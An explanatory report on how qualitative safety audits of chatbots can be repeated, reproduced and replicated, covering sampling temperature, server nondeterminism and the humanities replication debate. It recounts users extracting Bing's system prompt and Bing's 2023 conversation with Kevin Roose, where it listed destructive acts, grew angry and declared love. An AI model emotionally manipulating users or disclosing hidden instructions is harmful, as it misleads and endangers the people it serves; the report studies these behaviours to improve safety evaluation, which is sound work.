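# Making qualitative safety audits of chatbots reproducible

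## What is a qualitative safety audit of a chatbot, and what would it mean to reproduce one?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text. People ask chatbots about all kinds of things, including illness, self-harm and drugs, and a bad answer can hurt someone. A qualitative safety audit is one way to find out whether a chatbot gives such answers. The auditor holds a few realistic conversations with it, keeps the transcripts and reads them closely. An audit like this is hard to reproduce because a second person who types the same words into the same chatbot may get a different conversation, and may interpret the same conversation differently.

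### From model to product

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model takes in the text so far, including the user's message (the prompt) and the start of its own reply, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

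Berry (2026), in *LLMbench*, gives an example from a reply by Google's model Gemini 2.0 Flash about an essay by the novelist Italo Calvino. After the word "particularly", the most probable next token was "the", at about 15 percent, followed by "through" at 14 and "in" at 13. The model drew "concerning", at about 12 percent, and the rest of the sentence had to fit it. The reply was 399 tokens long, so the text could have gone another way at 399 points, though at many of them one token was far more probable than the rest. The temperature setting controls how often less probable tokens come up. Engineers call the result nondeterminism, meaning that identical inputs can produce different outputs.

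Most people use a chatbot as a product, which is the model plus whatever the company has built around it. Hidden instructions, called a system prompt, come before the user's first message. Filters block or delete certain text. Memory carries facts from old chats into new ones, routing selects which of several models answers, and account settings record details such as the user's age. Any of these can change a reply even when the model stays the same.

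Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which opened to its first users in February 2023, illustrates some of these layers. Users soon got it to display its system prompt. Microsoft confirmed that the text was genuine and, as the technology site BGR reported, described the rules as "part of an evolving list of controls". The same month, Microsoft announced in *The new Bing & Edge* a limit of five turns per chat session, a turn being one message from the user and one reply. Microsoft could change both the system prompt and the turn limit without retraining anything.

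Programmers can bypass most of these layers through an API, the programming interface through which software calls a model. An API suits large experiments because collecting many answers by hand in a chat window is tedious. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, used two companies' APIs to collect 5,400 answers to questions about bird flu. Some providers also offer snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions of a model that a programmer can request by name for as long as the provider serves them.

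However, findings from an API may not hold for the product. Dalla Pria and her co-authors set the temperature to 1.0 because most public chat interfaces use that value, and they take their results to reflect typical use. But an API test at the same temperature still lacks the product's system prompt, filters and memory. Their absence may matter little for a question about bird flu, but it could change the answer to a question from a 13-year-old's account.

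### Case audits

In this report, a case audit is a safety test in which someone reads and interprets the transcripts of a few chosen conversations with a chatbot. Such conversations form a large part of the risk assessments by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families. According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the researchers first ask the company for information, list every feature that needs testing and write a test plan specific to the product. Then they talk to it as teenagers would. They adopt personas, invented users who range from curious to vulnerable to provocative, and where possible they use accounts registered to minors with the protections for that age switched on. Some exchanges last one turn and others many. The researchers often run a prompt several times because the models "are not deterministic", and they supplement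 the conversations with industry benchmarks.

Campaigners and scholars also produce case audits. Some are close to this pattern. For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, talked to ChatGPT as three invented 13-year-olds. Others draw more on the study of literature, as when Berry compares two models' answers to the Calvino question word by word. That comparison uses close reading, the method on which case audits depend, though it is not a safety test. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (Klein, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the training behind this method, in which humanities researchers learn to understand a concept by interpreting one specific case and asking what went into its making.

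### Kevin Roose and Bing

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, produced the most famous transcript of this sort when he talked with the Bing chatbot for about two hours on the night of 14 February 2023. The newspaper published the whole exchange, which The Ringer (2023) put at 10,000 words. Roose asked the chatbot about its secret wishes and its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden side of a personality. The replies moved from courtesy to lists of destructive acts, then to anger, and finally to a declaration of love. Roose (2023) wrote in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that the declaration came "out of nowhere".

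Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024) disagree in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*. They read the transcript with the tools of linguistic anthropology, which studies how people use language in social life. They tried to leave aside what Roose or the chatbot might have felt and looked only at the wording, tracking politeness and repetition turn by turn.

In the theory they use, politeness includes giving the preferred response that many remarks have. A question calls for an answer, and someone who will not answer should soften the refusal with an apology or a reason. The chatbot's early replies fit this pattern. When Roose asked for its internal code name, which was Sydney, it refused with an apology and an explanation. Roose often did not follow the pattern himself. He asked intimate questions and ignored the ones the chatbot asked him in return.

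Then the chatbot began to produce lists of destructive acts that vanished from the screen. Roose took this for a safety filter. Jones and colleagues do not dispute that, but they also treat the deletion as what conversation analysts call a repair, an attempt to correct something that has caused trouble in the conversation. When the other party refuses a repair, an argument usually follows, as it did when Roose pressed for more of the deleted material. He apologised and the tone recovered. When he went back to the subject, text vanished again, and again he pressed. This time the chatbot asked whether it could tell him a secret, then said that it loved him.

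On this reading, the declaration was abrupt, but the conversation had long been leading up to it. Roose had spent most of the conversation asking for secrets and offering friendship while revealing little about himself, and a confession of love supplies both a secret and intimacy. The second thread, repetition, supports the same reading. Early on, the chatbot repeated Roose's phrases almost unchanged, which sounded mechanical. During the quarrel, it repeated his sentences with a word or two altered, so that his remark about vulnerability as the key to "relationships" became one about "trust". By the end, it was coining new words modelled on his. The three authors point out that lovers are known to echo each other's exact words.

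Anyone with the transcript can check the repetitions. The evidence for the explanation of the declaration is weaker, and the paper calls such explanations conjectural as long as nobody can inspect the network. One transcript also can't show what would have happened if Roose had answered a few of the chatbot's questions.

Still, the reading reveals things that a score would miss. If a grader had marked Bing's replies one at a time as safe or harmful, each deletion would probably have counted as a success, since the harmful text was gone, and the declaration of love as a separate and puzzling failure. The marks would not have linked the two, or recorded the slide from formal courtesy into sarcasm, which shows only across a series of replies. Common measures of language models check output for accuracy against a single set of reference answers, or for fluency and coherence, and Bing's replies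 were fluent throughout. Jones and his co-authors object that such measures don't assess whether a model ought to respond as it does.

The main advantage of a score is that other people can compute it again. The result of a case audit depends on someone's judgement, so it is less obvious what reproducing it would mean. Common Sense Media, for example, says that its ratings follow a framework that weighs the likelihood of a harm against its consequences, but that they are "not the mechanical output of a formula".

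### Three ways to get the same result again

Someone who wants to check a case audit could be after any of three things.

*Repeatability* is whether the same auditor gets similar results from the same system when repeating the test right away. Roose could have tested it by opening a fresh chat that same night and sending his messages again. A run is one complete execution of a prompt or conversation, started in a fresh chat. Single questions are easy to repeat, and Dalla Pria and colleagues ran each of theirs 30 times. A long conversation is harder to repeat because the auditor's messages depend on the chatbot's replies. Most of Roose's messages responded to particular replies, and an apology for having been too forward makes little sense if there was no quarrel. Repetition helps show how typical the first result was. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and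 Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, describe a single run as "one draw" from a distribution of possible results, and a single transcript doesn't show the shape of that distribution.

A qualitative audit is *reproducible* if another reader reaches the same conclusion from the same transcripts. This doesn't require access to the chatbot, which may no longer exist. Bing's transcript has in effect been tested this way, with mixed results. Roose found nothing earlier in the conversation that explained the declaration of love. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model. Several columnists thought that Roose's questions had prompted a familiar science-fiction story, and *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) explained the exchange in terms of improvised theatre. These accounts overlap in places but suggest different remedies.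 A company that blames the length of the chat will shorten chats, as Microsoft did, while one that blames the refused repairs might look at what its product does after a filter deletes something.

*Replicability* concerns a new auditor who gathers new conversations. Another journalist might have asked Bing about its hidden wishes in her own words, to see whether the conversation developed similarly. Within days of Roose's conversation, a two-hour exchange like his was no longer possible because chats were limited to five turns. She would also have struggled to find out which model she was testing, since Microsoft had not named it. *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023) reported that the company confirmed only in March that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks. The anthropological study, which appeared more than a year later, still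 attributes the conversation to the older GPT-3.

An audit can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Ten readers may agree about a transcript even though the chatbot never produces anything like it again. A chatbot may also behave in much the same way in every run while readers still disagree about whether that behaviour is harmful.

Disciplines disagree on what these three words mean. Barba's *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) traces "reproducible research" to a group of geophysicists at Stanford around 1990, who meant that colleagues could rebuild a paper's figures from the original data and code. Later writers reserved "replication" for a new study with new data. In 2009 a workshop paper on machine learning swapped the two meanings, and others followed, including the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, which adopted the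 swapped meanings in 2016 for the badges it awards to papers. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped them back to match the usage of other sciences.

Researchers who study language models define reproducibility in different ways. For Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, replicability means that the same data, code and model give the same results, and reproducibility means that the same model gives similar findings on new data. Dalla Pria and colleagues test "reproducibility" by rephrasing the question. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) starts from the ACM's current definitions, but it repeats studies of commercial models that had changed since the original work. It concludes that such repetition falls into a "grey area" between replicability and reproducibility, and uses the two terms interchangeably.

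Barba sees no solution except to define the words every time. Here they keep the senses given above: the same auditor again, another reader of the same transcripts, and a new auditor with new conversations. This is close to the usage in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), an American report meant for all fields of science. In that report, reproducing a result means running the same code on the same data, and in many cases the committee expects the results to agree almost bit for bit. A case audit relies on a person's reading instead of code, and two careful readers may disagree, so an auditor has to test their agreement. For replicability, the committee expects looser agreement, often a matter of degree rather than a pass or a fail, and this applies to chatbots with little change.

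A second audit can produce different results from the first for four reasons. The chatbot may have replied differently to the same words by chance. The auditor may have worded the first prompt or a later message differently. The company may have changed the system, or the readers may have judged the same text by different standards.

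## Should interpretive studies of chatbots be expected to replicate?

In medicine or psychology, a study loses credibility when other researchers repeat it and get different results. Scholars in the humanities have argued since 2018 about whether interpretive work should be held to the same standard. A case audit falls between the two. It makes factual claims about a product, as a drug trial does, but bases them on a close reading of a few texts.

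### The dispute in the humanities

Peels and Bouter (2018) make the case for replication in *Replication in Humanities Just as Desirable as in Sciences*. They note that much of the humanities is empirical, in that scholars gather data, such as letters or paintings, analyse them by some method and draw a conclusion. Others can therefore replicate such work by independently answering the same question with the same or similar methods, and a result is more trustworthy once an independent study has confirmed it. For example, researchers attributed the painting *Sunset at Montmajour* to Van Gogh partly on the evidence of a chemical analysis, which others can re-examine. Peels and Bouter count three things as replication: reanalysing the old data, collecting new data in the same way, and collecting new data in a modified way. Reanalysis corresponds to what this report calls reproducibility, and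 collecting new data to replicability.

De Rijcke and Penders (2018), in *Resist calls for replicability in the humanities*, answer that scholars ask not only who painted a picture but also what it means. That second question can have several valid answers at once, so differing answers needn't undermine each other. They add that people, unlike atoms or paintings, react to the researcher. Informants may resist or embrace a preliminary conclusion about themselves, and the study changes as it goes along. Peels and Bouter reply to this last point that medicine and psychology also study people, and still replicate studies.

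The point about meaning is harder to answer. De Rijcke and Penders had in mind that scholars may know a good deal about a work's meaning and still arrive at different, equally sound accounts of it. Peels (2019) leaves out this possibility in *Replicability and replication in the humanities*, where he argues that if scholars can gain knowledge of what a work means, they can gain it twice, and if they can't, the humanities have a bigger problem than replication.

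Peels's better argument is that a second reader catches passages that the first one forgot or misread, and brings other background knowledge. Agreement between them is therefore some evidence for their interpretation. Peels admits that rereading may not always work. New Testament scholars have disagreed since the 1960s over whether Paul meant good works in general or specific Jewish laws when he denied that good works bring salvation. The two camps may share too few assumptions for one to replicate the other's studies.

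Holbrook, Penders and de Rijcke, in *The humanities do not need a replication drive*, concede that many studies are replicable if replication only means answering the same question again. They mainly object to Peels and Bouter's proposal that funders require the studies they pay for to be replicable. They think this rule would exclude most sound work in the humanities, such as research on medieval literature, which depends on competing readings. In their view, scholars can instead account for their work by explaining what followed from their choices of method and their own part in the research.

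Peels later put the idea into practice. *Replication in the Humanities in Action* (Peels, Pear and colleagues, 2024) describes two replications of a chapter in *Science and Religion*, a 1991 book by the historian John Hedley Brooke. In one, the researchers went back to Brooke's sources, added new ones and re-examined his account of Protestantism and the rise of science. Brooke hadn't described his method in enough detail, so they had to reconstruct it from the text. He told them that the chapter came from two decades of reading, including sources he never cited. They found that several sources supported more than one reading, apparently equally well, but that at least one of Brooke's readings looked doubtful. Replication can therefore help identify poor interpretations even when a text has several good ones.

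Pim Huijnen and Pieter Huistra, two historians at Utrecht, would go only as far as following a historian's footnotes back to the sources to see how these led to the conclusion. If two scholars answer a historical question afresh, they argue, nobody should expect the same answer, "except perhaps" from identical twins. Peels and colleagues find that extreme. Replication experiments continue in any case. In *Replication as Epistemic Opportunity for the Humanities*, Rulkens, Stols-Witlox and Bouter discuss their replication of a study on the attribution of a Rembrandt.

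### Reproducibility in different kinds of research

Both camps have good examples because reproducibility means different things in different kinds of research. Leonelli (2018), in *Re-Thinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality*, links these differences to how much researchers control the conditions and how much they rely on statistics. Software developers control everything, so the same data should give the same output. Clinical researchers control a lot and expect similar results from repeated trials. In psychology or mouse research, control is limited, and a different result can be useful because it reveals a condition that matters. Leonelli calls this scoping reproducibility.

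Studies of rare or perishable material, such as an archaeological find, often cannot be repeated directly. Researchers then expect the expertise to be reproducible, meaning that any skilled person using the same methods and materials at that time and place would have got similar results. Holbrook, who advised the Brooke project despite his objections to a replication drive, thought the project probably belonged in this group. Trained observers, such as doctors reading scans, should likewise pick out similar patterns. Anthropologists who take part in a community's life, by contrast, assume that a colleague would make different observations. They therefore describe their own circumstances and commitments so that readers can judge how these affected the result.

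A case audit shares features with several of these. Sending prompts to a snapshot through an API is like an experiment on mice, in which many conditions are fixed but some can't be controlled. Roose's conversation with Bing was a one-time event, and reading its transcript is a bit like reading a scan. Roose was also a participant, since his messages shaped the replies. Asking whether such an audit "replicates" therefore combines several different questions.

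Leonelli also warns that a narrow demand for repetition can make reports worse, because researchers may write general protocols that leave out local details. Laboratories have left out the food, bedding and lighting of their mice, even though these can change the results. Auditors could make the same mistake by publishing a list of prompts without the account's age setting or the contents of the chatbot's memory.

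### Other standards for qualitative work

Long before this dispute, education researchers had proposed criteria for judging research that don't depend on repetition. Guba (1981) gave an early account of them in *Criteria for Assessing the Trustworthiness of Naturalistic Inquiries*, and Yvonna Lincoln and Guba developed them in their 1985 book *Naturalistic Inquiry*. Shenton (2004), in *Strategies for ensuring trustworthiness in qualitative research projects*, matches each of the four criteria with its conventional counterpart.

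*Credibility* replaces internal validity and concerns whether the methods lead to believable findings. An audit would be less credible if its teenage persona wrote like a lawyer. *Transferability* replaces generalisability and concerns which similar settings the findings might apply to, such as another age group or the paid version of the same product. *Dependability* replaces reliability, and a summary from Evergreen State College explains it as consistency with similar studies "within reasonable limits". *Confirmability* replaces objectivity and requires that an outsider can check how the researcher collected and interpreted the data.

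Lincoln and Guba use an audit of the research to check its dependability and confirmability. In their description, reproduced in a University of Connecticut guide to research methods, an outsider examines an audit trail made up of notes, documents and a running account such as the researcher's daily journal. The outsider judges dependability by examining the process, and confirmability by checking whether the data support the findings.

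For a chatbot, the audit trail would include the conversations the auditor discarded and the reasons for changing course. Readers could see, for example, that an auditor had tried eleven personas and published one. But even a perfect trail can't make up for runs the auditor never did.

### A text that could have come out differently

Two people who put the same question to a chatbot have probably read different answers, so their conclusions may differ even if they would interpret the same answer the same way. Critics who disagree about Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* don't normally have this problem, because they have read the same words.

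Literary scholars already handle texts that vary by making variorum editions, which print a work together with its variants so that readers can see what changed from one manuscript or printing to another. Berry applies the idea to language models, following a 2013 book that read a one-line computer program through its possible variants. Berry's tool LLMbench, released in April 2026, displays two replies side by side, marks the words that differ and lets the reader annotate both. It can also send one prompt up to twenty times. When the tool compared five Gemini 2.0 Flash replies to the Calvino prompt in pairs, they shared on average 42.4 percent of their words. One reply was 442 words long and another was 368.

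Word overlap doesn't show whether two replies agree in substance, since replies about a medicine could share few words and give the same sound advice, or share nearly all their words and differ in the dose. Someone still has to read them, and Berry describes the results as "interpretive readings, not measurements".

The figure does suggest that little can be concluded from the exact wording of a single reply. A critic may reasonably ask why Woolf chose one word over another, but if a chatbot's word was one of five almost equally probable ones, there may be nothing to explain. A warning missing from all five replies is more interesting.

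Variants also go out of date. Providers change models without changing their names, so Berry calls saved comparisons "historical artefacts". The saved file contains the prompt, the replies, the model's name, the temperature, the time and, if the provider supplies them, token probabilities. Google and OpenAI supplied these for the models Berry used, but Anthropic's public API did not. With the saved file, others can still reproduce the comparison after the model has changed and it can no longer be replicated.

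De Rijcke and Penders's point about people only partly applies to chatbots. A chatbot responds to an interviewer, as a person does, but with memory switched off, a new chat starts with no trace of the previous one. An interviewer can't reset a person this way. The company behind the chatbot is more like a human informant, because it can read a published audit and change the product. This is one reason a later auditor may find something different.

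In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for interpretation. They hold that three problems from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, are inherent in generative AI: meaning depends on context, several valid interpretations can coexist, and interpretations conflict. They call the systems "context machines" because a model computes each next token from the context. They therefore propose that evaluations run over several exchanges instead of one prompt, include people as well as machines, and judge whether a reply suits its setting.

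Context clearly matters in a safety audit, since the same advice about fasting could be harmless to one adult and dangerous to a teenager with an eating disorder. Klein and colleagues support a similar view by citing the literary theorist Roland Barthes, who held that a text's meaning depends on the reader's interpretation, not the author's intention. An auditor can therefore call a reply harmful without deciding whether a chatbot intends anything.

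It is less clear how far plurality extends. Kommers and colleagues are thinking mainly of things like letters, portraits and songs, and they accept standard tests for tasks with a single definition of success. Judging whether a dose of a common drug is lethal is close to such a task. Many replies in a case audit fall between these two kinds of case. For example, readers may reasonably disagree about whether a reply to a lonely teenager is kind or manipulative.

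Kommers and colleagues also treat the range of probable next tokens as a form of plurality, which confuses variation between replies with ambiguity in a single reply. An auditor can measure the variation by running the prompt more often, but more runs won't settle what any one reply means. Readers need better arguments or clearer rules to judge that.

### Four kinds of claim

Separating an audit's claims makes much of the dispute easier to settle for chatbots. Most of the claims fall into four kinds, and each kind needs a different check.

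An *existence claim* is that a chatbot can behave in a certain way, for instance that Bing could declare its love to a journalist. One authentic transcript is enough to establish it, so the claim has to be reproducible from the record but doesn't have to be replicable. A single occurrence can matter a great deal for safety, although Leonelli quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's view that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". If a company promises that its product never gives children certain advice, one case proves the promise false. Twenty later runs without the behaviour don't refute an existence claim, since something that happens once in a hundred runs will be absent from twenty about four times out of five. Evidence that the transcript was forged would refute it, as would a hidden instruction telling the chatbot to behave that way.

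A claim about how often the behaviour occurs is a *rate claim*. To support one, the auditor must do many runs, count all of them, and report the prompts and settings. New runs under the same conditions refute the claim if a statistical test shows that their rate differs by more than chance would explain. A rate for one prompt on one day only has to be repeatable, but a rate for a whole class of users has to be replicated by other auditors with other prompts. It's easy to slip from an existence claim into a rate claim. For example, "The chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice" sounds like a statement about what usually happens, even if the evidence is one transcript.

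A *pattern claim* describes how a failure unfolds. Jones and his co-authors made one when they traced Bing's declaration of love back to a series of repairs that the user had refused. The evidence begins with passages in the transcript, and another reader can refute the claim by showing that those passages don't support it. To test whether the pattern holds more widely, auditors need new conversations that reach the same point in different words, and some that leave out the supposed cause. If Bing had declared its love just as readily to users who accepted its repairs, the explanation would have been doubtful.

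Repeating Roose's messages word for word would contribute little to this. Leonelli's scoping reproducibility is a better model, because differences between the conversations show what the pattern depends on. Holbrook and colleagues' defence of competing readings is also strongest here. The length of the chat and the refused repairs may both have contributed to the declaration, so a second explanation doesn't necessarily rule out the first.

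A *comparison claim* is a claim that one chatbot, version or persona does worse than another. One reply from each is poor evidence for such a claim, as Berry's figures show. A reply from Gemini and one from OpenAI's GPT-4o had a word overlap of 37.1 percent, not far below the average of 42.4 percent among Gemini's own replies. This is only one pair, and the two percentages may not be strictly comparable, but someone with just two replies could easily mistake chance variation for a difference between the models.

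A claim that two systems differ has better support if each is run several times, in the same period and with the same prompts and settings. The same readers should judge all the replies, preferably without knowing which system wrote them. The claim fails if the difference disappears in new runs, or if only one of the accounts had memory switched on. A new auditor needs to replicate the comparison, but may not have long to do so, because a change to either system would end the opportunity.

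## Why does the same prompt give different answers?

Some variation between runs is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random. An engineer can switch off the random draw, but the answers may still differ because the server's arithmetic changes slightly with the amount of traffic. Chatbot products can also send the model different text when a user types the same words twice.

### Random choice and temperature

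Before each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability and $T$ is the temperature. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, so probable tokens become even more probable. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps and gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

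Suppose a chatbot can begin its reply to a dangerous request in only two ways. At a temperature of 1, it opens with a refusal 95 percent of the time and with a compliant phrase 5 percent of the time, so the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of refusal. Changing the temperature to $T$ raises these odds to the power $1/T$. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds become 19 squared, or 361 to 1, and the chance of a compliant opening falls to about 0.3 percent. At 1.5, the odds fall to about 7 to 1, and the chance of a compliant opening rises to about 12 percent.

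Real replies can open in many more ways, and a reply that starts with a refusal may still comply later. But the example shows how an audit at a low temperature can miss a failure that users see. If the product runs at temperature 1, one user in twenty gets the compliant opening, while an auditor who tests at 0.5 sees it about once in 360 runs.

Lowering the temperature can make a chatbot look less safe, because it makes the model's most likely behavior even more likely. If the model had a 60 percent chance of starting to comply and a 40 percent chance of starting to refuse at a temperature of 1, the chance of starting to comply would rise to 69 percent at 0.5.

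Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. One common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 90 percent. In the first example, the refusal alone reaches that threshold, so the compliant opening would never appear at a temperature of 1. An auditor who reports the temperature but not the top-p value has left out a setting that could determine the result.

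The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which computes random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the same seed reproduces the same text only if the model, the text it receives, the sampling settings and the numerical environment stay the same. The numerical environment rarely stays the same on a company's servers.

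### Arithmetic that depends on other users

The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so the software instead takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. This involves no random draw, so the same prompt should give the same reply.

The same prompt can give different answers because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use. In BF16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and it rounds down to 1 again after adding 0.0027.

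A model does many additions for each token, and doing them in a different order can shift the probabilities slightly. This matters when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues compared two runs in which a model was about to write either "know" or "have". "Know" led by 49.75 percent to 43.91 in one run, and "have" led by 46.65 percent to 46.64 in the other. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run, and the rest of each output depended on that word.

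Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, repeated the same matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, and got exactly the same result. They showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that the main cause of differing answers is not the one many engineers had blamed, which was that GPUs do many calculations at once and may finish them in a varying order.

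To save time, a server groups requests from several users into a batch and processes them together. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Batch size depends on traffic, which "nondeterministically varies" (He, quoted in Willison, 2025). The same prompt may therefore get one answer when traffic is light and another when it is heavy, even though the model hasn't changed.

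He's team wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a test described in lecture slides by Nowrin, the team asked a model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. With ordinary kernels, they got 80 different replies, and the most common came up only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens and then began to diverge. With the new kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

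The fix made the model slower. One job took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62 percent longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), published less than two weeks after He's post, reported an average slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. On a shared server, the slowdown can also affect other requests. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for a deterministic answer forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56 percent.

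Slowness has since become a weaker excuse for not running models deterministically. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, kept most of the fast kernels and fixed only the values that decide which kernel the server uses. Their system took 4 to 17 percent longer per token than the standard settings, whereas the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) reports an overhead of 5 to 7 percent for another method, which keeps the batch shape constant. Both methods have to run on the server, so an outside auditor can use them only if she hosts the model herself or the company agrees.

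Another cause, besides batching, is that servers often store their calculations for text they have already processed and reuse them when the same text comes in again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse can change the output even when a request runs alone. With reuse switched off, the answers repeated token for token. This matters in long conversations because the model usually receives all the earlier turns again with each new message.

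### Why repeated runs at temperature zero are a poor sample

At temperature zero, rounding errors change a chatbot's reply mostly when the likeliest next tokens are nearly tied, so even 80 different replies may not show the range of what it can say. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four open models in batches of different sizes and found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved.

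In the example with two openings, a refusal at 95 percent would almost certainly remain more likely than a compliant phrase at 5 percent. A thousand runs at temperature zero could therefore produce many differently worded refusals but never the compliant opening that one user in twenty receives. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes a measure of the randomness that remains at temperature zero, which could help an auditor compare providers. Repeated runs at temperature zero still can't replace sampling at the temperature the product uses.

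### What the product adds

Setting a seed or improving the arithmetic doesn't help if the model receives different text. Hydari and Iqbal list several ways this happens even when the user's message stays the same. The product may retrieve different documents, add something from memory or offer the model different tools. They write that in such cases the model call "is not actually repeated under the same conditions".

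Suppose an auditor tests a question about extreme dieting on Monday and repeats it on Tuesday. If memory is on, the second prompt may include a note that this user has been asking about diets, and the chatbot may answer more cautiously. If web search is on, the chatbot may find a page on Tuesday that wasn't there on Monday. The service may also route the question to a small, fast model on Monday and a larger one on Tuesday, which is hard to detect from outside.

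Companies also run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to different versions of a product to see which works better. Two auditors with identical settings could be in different groups without knowing it, so their reports could disagree even if both accurately describe what they saw.

Ordinary users have the same difficulty. A ChatGPT user who got conflicting answers wondered in *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* (2026) whether the conversation history was responsible, but noted that many possible causes are hard for users to control. An auditor can at least switch off memory and search where the product allows it. If her audit covers search, she can save the pages the chatbot cites so that later readers can see its sources.

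### How often do answers repeat?

*Same Prompt, Different Answer* (Rover, Siqueira and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,104 experiments on how often models repeat their own output. The researchers gave eight models tasks such as summarising a scientific abstract in three sentences or extracting five facts from it. They usually ran each prompt five times, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed where the provider accepted one. Models reached through an API reproduced their own output 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 95.6 percent for models on the researchers' own computers.

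The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Where it ran | Exact repeats, extracting facts | Exact repeats, summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Own computer | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | Own computer | 99% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B | Own computer | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek Chat | API | 80% | 76% |
| GPT-4 | API | 44% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | API | 19% | 2% |
| Perplexity Sonar | API, with web search | 10% | 1% |

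The meaning of these percentages isn't entirely clear. In their supplement, Rover and colleagues define the rate as the share of abstracts for which all five replies were identical. But they also give single abstracts a rate of 0.644, when that definition would allow only 0 or 1, so they probably counted matching pairs of replies.

The comparison is also confounded by model size, since the models on the researchers' own computers were all small. As a check, the team also ran Llama 3 8B through a cloud provider. In later experiments, its answers there were about as consistent as the local models' answers, so cloud hosting alone doesn't explain the gap. The researchers blame the complexity of the large companies' systems, which is plausible, but the models themselves may also contribute. Fu and colleagues point out that a model's output should vary less if its answers are shorter or if it is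 nearly certain of most of its tokens.

Conversations are even less likely than single answers to come out the same twice. When the researchers asked for a summary and then two revisions, GPT-4o's output matched across runs 9 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1 percent. Each reply becomes part of the next prompt, so an early difference affects later replies. Many case audits run far longer than three turns, and an auditor who repeats one through an API should expect a different transcript even if she sends the same messages.

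Other researchers have asked whether the answers stay correct, which is a looser test than whether the text stays the same. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues ran five models ten times on each of eight tasks, with settings that should have made the output deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15 percent between runs. An earlier version of their study, *LLM Stability* (2024), measured repetition separately for the full text and for the final answer, such as the chosen option in a multiple-choice question. The full text rarely repeated, and the final answers repeated much more often, though still rarely in all five runs.

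Yuan and colleagues tested four open models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One was a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers. In BF16, its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these configurations, and its reply lengths varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both variations disappeared in a 32-bit format, which rounds much more finely.

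The 9-point difference is close to a worst case. The competition set has only 30 problems, so each changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. Most safety audits use few prompts, so their percentages are likely to vary widely, like those on the smaller set.

### Different words, same behaviour

For most safety questions, repeating the exact wording matters little. Fifty differently worded refusals would score zero for exact repetition, even though the chatbot refused every time.

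*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of stability. *Bitwise determinism* means the output is identical, bit for bit. *Distributional reproducibility* means the different kinds of reply occur at the same rates, even though individual replies vary. *Semantic stability* means the meaning or outcome stays the same. A claim about how often a chatbot does something requires distributional reproducibility. If a chatbot gives harmful advice in 5 percent of runs this week, another auditor should find about 5 percent under the same conditions, though the harmful replies may be worded completely differently.

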